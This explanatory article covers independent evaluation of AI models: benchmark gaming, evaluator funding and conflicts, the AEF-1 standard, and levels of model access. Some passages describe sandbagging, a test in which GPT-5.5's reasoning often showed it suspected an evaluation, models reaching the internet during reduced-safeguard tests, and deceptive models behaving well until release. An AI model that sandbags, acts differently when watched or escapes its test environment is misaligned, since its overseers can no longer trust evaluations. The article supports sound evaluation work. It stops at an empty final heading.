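# Independent third-party evaluation of AI models and its effect on benchmark gaming

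## What a benchmark score is and why developers have reason to inflate it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, programming problems or games, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists, investors and regulators read them as evidence of what the model can do. Some organisations that neither build nor buy the model rerun these benchmarks or write their own, and publish the results. Demand for this outside testing comes largely from suspicion of benchmark gaming, which means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

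Benchmarks date from the late 1950s. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies them, describes the method in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. The data is split into a training set and a test set, people can use the training set however they like, and models are ranked on the test set. The results have shifted research funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark, on which leading AI methods did no better than simple statistics, helped cause a long funding shortage, and how the image benchmark ImageNet ended it in 2012. The method depends on keeping the test set out of training. This condition now often fails because language models learn from text gathered across the web, where popular benchmarks also appear.

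### From a question to a headline

One example is the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI curated in 2024 and describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each of its 500 problems began as a fault that someone reported in one of 12 public software projects and that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests that will decide the result. Some of these tests fail until the fault is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes.

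A harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which a model runs on a benchmark. It determines, for instance, whether the model can execute the code it writes and how long it may keep trying. Harnesses differ between testers. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses its own harness, which it upgraded substantially in February 2026, and that it runs 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it could validate on its own machines. Scores that Epoch and a developer report under the same benchmark name can therefore come from different measurements.

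The score is the percentage of passes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, or about 475 passes on 500 problems. Anthropic published the figure in its system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) copied it into a table beside 88.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and a blank for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For this benchmark, the table lists only the models' scores, without the harness or number of attempts.

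A headline can leave out even more about what a benchmark measures. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in games it has never played and rates how efficiently it learns the rules. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 had the best result, 30.2%, when Anthropic released it. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the new model's score as 99.9%. Within hours, 李 (2026) announced in a Chinese technology press headline, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, that Astra had earned almost full marks on "the AGI test" (artificial general intelligence). The headline presented a set of games as a test of general intelligence. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) had already objected to this step in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, arguing that any benchmark is finite and specific and so cannot represent general ability. Outside tests from the same week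 as the launch gave some support to their caution. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Astra scored 61 on a broad index, level with its predecessor and five points below Claude Fable 5.1.

### What different testers can establish

A self-reported score is a benchmark result that the model's developer measured and published. If the developer is honest, the score shows that the model reached that figure under conditions the developer chose. The developer also knows what went into the training data, how many versions it tried and which results it left out, but readers learn these things only if the developer discloses them.

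Third-party evaluation is testing by an organization that neither built the model nor is buying it. Such an organization can run several companies' models through the same harness, which allows a fairer comparison than figures from separate launch posts, and it usually has less reason to hide a bad result. But it cannot see how a model was trained. If the questions are public and the model learned the answers, an outside tester who reruns the benchmark will reproduce the inflated score.

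An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, and it covers more than model testing. An auditor with access to the records could count how many versions a developer tried, or search the training data for test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports such a search of the training data for Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reports results, appeared in that data word for word. Rerunning ZebraLogic could at most have raised a suspicion of this overlap. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

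Few commercial models are open to such a search. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, notes that evaluators typically have "black-box" access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs, and that this undercuts rigorous audits.

### Six ways a score can rise

A score can go up because the model improved, because the developer trained it on the test task, because test data got into the training data (contamination), because the test harness favoured the model, or because the developer disclosed results selectively or chose which benchmarks to report.

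Real improvement does happen, and one experiment separates it fairly cleanly from training on the test task, which means practising the kind of task a benchmark uses without seeing its actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, took 56 language models and two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They fitted each model's accuracy *A* as

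*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point below which models only guess, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training on similar tasks and fitted the equation again. θ dropped to half a percentage point on both benchmarks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the newer models' apparent advantage came mostly from practice on similar tasks. Accuracy still rose with computing power, so larger training runs did improve the models.

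Researchers disagree about whether such practice is gaming. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say it is "not a malpractice", since developers have good reason to prepare a model for the tasks people will give it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats a similar practice, choosing training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench problems, as an implicit form of gaming. If the practice also helps with a customer's own code, the model's ability has risen along with its score, but if it helps only on the benchmark, it fits the definition of gaming, whatever the developer intended.

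Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, whether deliberate or not. OpenAI looked for it by having one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per SWE-bench Verified problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks. OpenAI's reviewers also examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed. They judged 59.4% of them, about 82, to be extremely difficult or impossible to solve because of flaws in the problem descriptions or tests. One hidden test requires a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentions. A model that scores 95% on the full set fails only 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of those 82. Either the reviewers were too harsh, the model had information missing from the problem descriptions,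 or, probably, both to some degree. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 had recalled, from a project's release notes, a detail that only the hidden tests required.

Knowingly training on test questions is gaming, and nobody in this literature defends it. Accidental contamination distorts the score just as much, but the fair complaint there is that developers don't disclose it. One study that Eriksson and colleagues cite found that the developers of only 9 of 30 models reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

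A model's score can also rise through what Spiesberger and colleagues call "soft contamination", which is training on problems that match a test question in substance but not in wording. They found such matches in Olmo 3's training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and no standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of them. When they added matches for half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at roughly their natural rate, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. Gains in their experiments mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, though the check for MuSR was weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the comparison test. A developer can benefit from soft contamination without knowing it, so "gaming" seems the wrong word unless the developer went looking for such material.

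A developer can raise a model's score by using a favourable harness, without changing the model. In R&D World's table of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0 as a single agent and 93.3 as a team of several. The weaker Opus 4.8 scored 88.5 as a team, so a reader who compared that with Mythos 5's single-agent score would wrongly rank Opus 4.8 higher. Running a team of agents is legitimate if customers can do the same and the developer states the setting. It becomes gaming when a developer hides the setting, or tunes its own harness and runs a rival's model on a poor one.

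Selective disclosure means testing several models or settings and publishing only the favourable results. Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the results were "fudged a little bit", because the team had not run the same model on every benchmark. This is gaming because no single available model has all the reported scores. Even without such mixing, selective disclosure can raise a score by chance. Suppose ten versions of a model each have an 80% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. The best of the ten will score nearly 83% on average, so a developer who publishes only that version's score gains almost three points from noise.

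A developer's choice of which benchmarks to report is harder to judge, since every table leaves something out. OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, which is why the entry for GPT-5.5 is blank. The evidence suggests that OpenAI wasn't trying to hide a rival's lead, since it published its reasons and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 against Fable 5's 80.0. Astra's launch is less clear, because OpenAI's post called the model state of the art in software engineering, whereas Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, combined the software benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks and put Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1, 164 to 167. Reporting only flattering benchmarks misleads readers even when every number is accurate, but an outsider can rarely show that a developer chose them because they were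 flattering.

### Faults that nobody planned

Gaming is one of nine groups of problems in the review by Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The others are:

- poor collection and documentation of the test data
- a weak link between the test and the ability it claims to measure
- neglect of the social setting in which people will use the model
- narrow coverage, mostly of English text
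- the commercial roots of many benchmarks
- benchmarks that become standard through citation more than merit
- saturation, where models score so high that the test no longer separates them
- risks that no test-writer foresaw

The reviewers started from the paper by Raji and colleagues, followed citations outward, and kept only work whose main purpose was criticism. Their list therefore shows what can go wrong, but not how often.

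Some of these faults raise scores unintentionally. In one case from the review, a model seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but was detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Other faults lower scores. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists checked the questions, reference answers and grading in six physics benchmarks. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of the rise may come from the change of questions, since the corrected score covers only those kept after the review. Even so, most of the supposed errors that the physicists examined were faults of the benchmark. Developers can also have a motive to score low, for instance on tests of dangerous abilities that might attract regulation. Deliberate underperformance of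 this kind is known as sandbagging.

### Why the score becomes a target

Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When nobody gains from a high benchmark score, the score mainly reflects the model's ability. Once customers and investors reward high scores, developers benefit as much from raising a score with a better harness as with a better model, provided that readers cannot tell the difference, and a better harness usually costs much less.

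The law does not imply that scores become worthless. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that ImageNet survived nearly a decade of fierce competition, and that models kept their order on other image collections even though their scores did not hold up. He doubts that language model rankings are as stable. The models' preparation for the tests is unequal and unknown, and on popular benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

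Buyers keep using scores because judging a model directly is expensive. They would have to assemble realistic tasks, run several models on them, pay people who know the work to grade the results, and repeat the process a few months later when new models appear. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI judged models this way, using tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Developers know that a company without that kind of staff has to choose from the published tables.

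## Deciding whether an evaluator is independent

Buyers who choose a model from published tables can at least check who produced them. Outside evaluators range from charities to companies that earn much of their money from AI developers, and many are independent in one respect but not in another. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do unaided, accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it did 12 of the 15 it lists in partnership with the models' developers.

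### Who tests models and who pays them

| Evaluator | What it tests | Who pays | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | What AI agents can do alone, and whether developers could lose control of them | Donors, plus a small European Union contract | Nothing to developers |
| Epoch AI | Mathematics, software and general ability | Mostly philanthropic grants | Benchmarks made to order |
| Apollo Research | Deceptive behaviour by models | Philanthropists, at first | A product called Watcher |
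| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | British government | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Security risks, including those of foreign models | US government | Nothing |
| HELM | Standard benchmarks, rerun under common settings | Stanford University and research funders | Nothing |
| Artificial Analysis | A broad index of ability, plus speed and price | Customers and investors | Subscriptions and private benchmarking |
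| Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | Customers and investors | Evaluations for developers |
| Scale AI | Expert-written exams and software tasks | Customers and investors, chiefly Meta | Training data and evaluations |

METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most advanced models, and has taken no money from the companies themselves. It does rely on them for "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. AVERI, an institute for AI audits that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has a looser policy on gifts. According to The Decoder, the donors of its first $7.5 million included employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage presented as "people who know where the bodies are buried". Some of these donors may well want stricter oversight, but outsiders cannot check their motives. A rule that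 excludes such donors is easy for outsiders to understand.

Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, so neither has to please customers, but governments have their own aims. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI, and in September 2025 it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The findings may be sound, but a careful reader would want a tester outside the United States to confirm them. The British institute also gives money to METR, so agreement between them is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators with no ties to each other.

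Companies that rank models have more to gain. Arena began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, where visitors compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. It became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May. It sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks, which can affect its independence even if it never tampers with votes. For example, Arena decides how many unreleased models a developer may enter, and a generous limit pleases its customers. Artificial Analysis also does private benchmarking for developers, but many of the tests in its index are public, so others can check its figures.

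Scale AI's position is the most complicated. It sells developers training data written by specialists, and it also writes benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its own AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore compare their models on a test from a company in which a rival holds nearly half the shares. The data business was a problem even before the deal. Scale knows better than anyone what its benchmarks reward, and its customers would pay for data that prepares a model for them. This gives Scale a motive to sell such data, but it isn't evidence that Scale has done so.

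### Five questions about a test

A reader can uncover most of these ties by asking five questions.

- Who chose the test? A developer that picks the benchmark can pick one that suits its model, and a developer that sees the questions can prepare for them. Google DeepMind staff ruled out the second problem in a recent pilot, writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).
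- Who controls the computing power and the access to the model? Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, describe Uhura, a benchmark that African researchers designed but ran with free credits from OpenAI, one of the developers whose models they were testing.
- Who can stop publication? Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it did not even ask for redactions.
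- Who pays? Free use of models, investments and other contracts count as well as fees.
- Does the pay depend on the result? Few contracts would say so openly. The usual pressure is the hope of another contract, and in a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

### The AEF-1 standard

An organisation can be independent in one test and not in another, so it makes sense to judge each evaluation separately. AEF-1 is a standard for doing this. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published the first version in December 2025. Adan and colleagues summarise the main conditions. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time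 for thorough work, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. It must also be open about its methods.

These are minimum conditions, but a serious evaluation can still miss some of them. Adan and colleagues checked eight evaluations that involved African evaluators and found that none documented every condition for those evaluators. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. A missed condition is a reason to examine that part of the evaluation more closely, but not enough on its own to reject the result.

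AEF-1 also has rules on conflicts of interest, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticizes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, and a checklist covers specific ones, such as staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no to that item. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

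Bak-Coleman has found cases that fall into this gap. One person on METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the checklist answer on employment was still no. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card later helped write an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce, another evaluator.

The rule on control has a similar gap. It mentions only the developer under test, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking the rule. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman does not allege that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and if Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. American heart specialists go further than disclosure when they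 write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote.

The criticism of the checklist is sound, though the harm so far looks modest. METR itself disclosed the job talks that Bak-Coleman cites, and AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts seems to cover a recent job even if no checklist question mentions it. But that duty lets evaluators decide which of their past ties are relevant, and outsiders have little reason to leave this decision to them. A question about ties from the last four years would fix this with almost no extra work.

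The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for stricter conditions for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any evaluator that a frontier company owns or governs, that does other significant business with such companies, or that accepts a reward that depends on its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

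The consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic lists among its evaluators, could pass Anthropic's test of independence but fail the forum's. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but since December 2025 the two have been partners in bringing Anthropic's models to large companies.

### Who ran the models in joint government tests

AEF-1 assumes that an evaluator has the means to run a test. Adan and colleagues ask who has those means. Their framework, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. It divides power into design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Access refers to the terms on which others supply these resources, such as time limits. Adequacy refers to whether the test is rigorous and suits the setting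 where people will use the model. Evaluators are independent if they can choose their targets, publish freely, go on to evaluate later models and probe for weaknesses without risking their access.

The researchers applied the framework to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. In some, African participants supplied only data, labour or limited design work to tests that others controlled, which the researchers call extractive collaboration. In others, African participants designed a test but needed someone else's resources to run it, which the researchers call dependent innovation. Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition in Uganda and the South African project SAfriSenti were the only projects to control both the design and the infrastructure, and the only ones to reach high independence. Projects that controlled only the design were at most partially independent. The researchers point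 out that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

This way of classifying resources is useful well beyond Africa. A philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own because no provider can withdraw it at will, while free credits from a provider count only partly as its own. By that rule, METR fully controls what it buys with donations, but not the free tokens it gets from providers.

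Adan and colleagues then examined three joint tests by a network of government institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the members as the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. In all three tests, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore ran the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In July 2025, Kenya also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but a lead institute ran them. Canada also has no documented run in any of the three exercises, so national wealth does not explain the division of work. The records do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted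 a larger role.

A joint report is weaker evidence than the number of names on it suggests. At least six of the nine participants ran models in the July 2025 exercise, and some ran variations on the main tests. Errors in a shared scoring tool would affect every institute that used it. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part. Kenya could have spotted mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the tool.

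### FrontierMath and its owner

Non-profit evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians had written the problems for Epoch, which kept them off the web. OpenAI had paid for the work, owned the 300 core problems, and could see both the questions and the solutions for most of them. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, which it advertised that December partly by citing a FrontierMath score. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train the model on the problems.

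Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support around the time of the o3 announcement, in a revision of its paper that few people noticed. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of the support only in January 2025. Epoch then admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

Judged by the five questions, the arrangement was partly sound. Mathematicians working for Epoch wrote the test, and there is no sign that Epoch's fee depended on any model's score. But the developer that paid for the test also owned it, could see most of the answers and kept the arrangement secret. Its promise not to train on the problems offered limited protection even if fully kept, because a company can still use the problems to choose between several versions of a model, and the chosen version's score will then be partly luck.

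Branford and Kraft conclude that such behaviour invalidates the idea of AI evaluation. That seems too strong, since they offer no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But readers had no way to tell whether it had, and most did not know to ask when they first saw the o3 score.

Epoch now discloses OpenAI's ownership and access alongside the benchmark, runs the test itself and withholds some of the answers. OpenAI also paid for Tier 4, a harder set of about 50 problems added in 2025, but Epoch withheld 20 of them from the company. If an OpenAI model did much better on the problems OpenAI has seen than on the rest, readers would have reason to be suspicious.

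The check is weak, however. Suppose that a model can really solve 40% of both groups, 28 problems that OpenAI has seen and 20 that it has not. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/28 + 1/20)) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 points or more. Epoch found a neater solution in January 2026, when it published a collection of unsolved mathematical problems. Nobody could leak the answers, because nobody had them.

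### Tests from interested parties

Ownership can also change after a test appears. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, five months before Meta bought into Scale and hired Wang. Meta's stake cannot have shaped the original questions, but it could affect later corrections to them. In Sous's study, one OpenAI model's score on the physics part rose by more than 30 points after physicists had reviewed the questions. Whoever decides which questions to correct can therefore change a ranking even if the models stay the same. Readers have some protection because most of the questions are public and outsiders can publish their own corrections, as those physicists did.

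In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test for its own models and its rivals'. The test consists of easy questions, such as school arithmetic, which each model must answer many times. A model earns credit for a question only if it is right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

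This result is easier to believe than one with Gemini on top, because a test that a rival wins brings its maker less publicity. It does not prove that the test is neutral. Google chose the subject, the questions and the scoring rule, and third place among about 18 models may still be higher than Gemini deserves. The order depends especially on the scoring rule. When one correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%, too close together to rank meaningfully. Customers need consistency, which is a good reason to require it, but a developer that knew its own model was consistent would have had another reason to do so.

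### Goodwill and shared staff

Money and ownership are fairly easy to trace, but critics of the non-profit evaluators worry as much about social ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had been criticized for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers and has long supported work on AI risk.

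Bak-Coleman (2026) develops this into an argument about structure in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, those charities start or support evaluators, and staff move freely between all of them. He asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. He takes his standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which staff must imagine full disclosure and ask whether an unaffiliated reasonable person would "have materially less trust in the assessment". On this view, the honesty of individuals is irrelevant, because the public has to be able to trust evaluators it does not know.

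Dependence on access makes the problem worse, because an evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation has reason to stay welcome. It can do so without lying, by choosing safer topics or softening its wording. The developer also benefits from the evaluator's name. METR had to correct an inflated impression of its role in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which asked people not to consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. The work had been an informal pilot under confidentiality agreements, METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would influence the release.

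The best evidence of METR's independence is its record. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, METR publicly disagreed with the company. Anthropic's risk report covered models from July that might speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that wrote only what Anthropic wanted would have left that out. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question, judging the catastrophic risk from those models to be low, so the episode shows some independence but was not a hard test of it.

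Evaluators can also publish their evidence, so that nobody has to take their word. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in her own name, argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks the science of these risks is too young to base safety standards on opaque judgement. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic soon redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers still have to trust it, so its donors and staffing matter more than if everything were public.

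Having several evaluators would help if they were independent of one another. The forum's open letter calls for this, and in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered all four good choices, although the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. But evaluators that share donors and recruit from the same pool may also share blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

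Few people outside the companies understand frontier models, which is the usual defence for sharing staff with them. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. This is a fair reason to employ people who used to work for developers, but it doesn't justify letting them assess a company while they discuss a job there, because the evaluator could move them to another company's model and still use their expertise.

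The pressure on evaluators will probably grow, because the closer the access they need, the more they lose if the developer withdraws it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier in development. This is probably right, though Apollo has an interest in the matter, having taken steps to become an embedded evaluator itself.

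The objection is weaker for ordinary benchmark scores, where it matters more who owns the questions and what other business the tester has. Anyone with a paid account can run a public benchmark on a commercial model after its release, without favours from the developer. If the model can be downloaded, the tester does not need an account. The three evaluations that METR lists as having no company involvement were all of downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

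## Getting access to the model and the right to publish

An evaluator with a paid account can rerun a public benchmark, but can't find out what went into the training data, how the model behaves without its safety filters, or what the developer's unreleased models can do. The evaluator needs the developer's help to learn these things, and developers usually want some control over publication in return.

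*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates what a developer can offer evaluators into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The paper covers dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, but most of its points also apply to ordinary benchmarks.

### What each level of access can show

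Testing the public service after release costs the developer almost nothing in time or secrecy. It shows what customers get, which is often all that a benchmark score claims to show. It is a poor way to find out what the model can do at its best, because safety filters can block an answer that the model knows. Limits on the number of requests also make rare behaviour hard to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that a model does once in 1,000 answers, a tester needs *n* answers, where

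1 − 0.999ⁿ = 0.95

which gives *n* ≈ 3,000. If the behaviour is dangerous, the public already has the model by the time the tester finds it.

Access to an early version lets the evaluator warn the developer before release, and lets readers see an outside score on launch day. The developer has to trust the evaluator with commercial secrets, including the model's existence. METR (2026) tells only the researchers directly involved which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. The model may also change before launch, so that the outside score no longer describes the product. In 2025 outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that it could try to reproduce them on both the early and the final versions, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. This check is sensible but not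 independent, because the company performs it.

Some evaluators get a version of the model without the usual protections. Developers normally train models to refuse harmful requests and filter their inputs and outputs. Without these protections, an evaluator can measure what the model would do for someone who had found a way around them. Testers of GPT-5's skills in cybersecurity and biology worked both with and without the protections, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This kind of access poses risks to safety as well as secrecy. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, but in another, the testing company Irregular had meant to keep the model offline.

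Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually show customers only a summary, partly because rivals could train their own models on the full text. An evaluator who can read the full reasoning can check why a model gave an answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research told the company's GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would fail on purpose. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour. Apollo could not have learned this from the answers alone.

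Access to the model's internals can make a measurement more precise. A language model computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. Suppose that it has a 70% chance of choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who asks ten times and counts the right answers gets an estimate with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probabilities reads off 70% from a single request. The method works less well for long answers that a model reasons its way through. Evaluators with deeper access can also train the model further, which may bring out abilities that safety training had only suppressed, or examine the activity inside it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need this because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release.

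Developers worry about such access because the probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and full access might help someone reconstruct the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators run their analyses there.

Company documents are often more useful than the model's internals for investigating benchmark gaming, because they can reveal contamination and selective disclosure. Charnock and colleagues grade what companies share from minimal to comprehensive. For internal test results, the minimum is a short statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's, and the maximum is the full reports. Training data disclosure can range from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the whole collection. Developers guard their training data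 closely, since a rival could copy how they choose and prepare it.

Evaluators have secrets too, mainly their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any access arrangement has to protect both sides. One simple measure, which Anthropic uses for outside tests, is a setting that prevents the company from storing anything the evaluator sends.

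Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. AL1 lets an evaluator send inputs and see outputs, with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. AL2 adds access to some of the internals and substantial information, for models with a large jump in ability. AL3 gives full access and information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. The scale is better suited to evaluating dangerous abilities than to checking benchmark scores. To check for contamination, an evaluator needs to search the training data, which AL3 allows, but has little use for AL3's access to the internals.

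### How much time evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that fail. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies that year for the longest period they had given an outside evaluator before a release, one answered more than three weeks and another more than two.

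Time spent on testing is a problem for a developer that wants to launch before its rivals. Evaluators can reduce this conflict by testing on a fixed schedule instead of before each release. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) this way, examining four companies over the same four weeks. The drawback is that the findings go out of date. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March and the report came out on 19 May, a long gap when developers release new models every few months.

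### Who decides what readers learn

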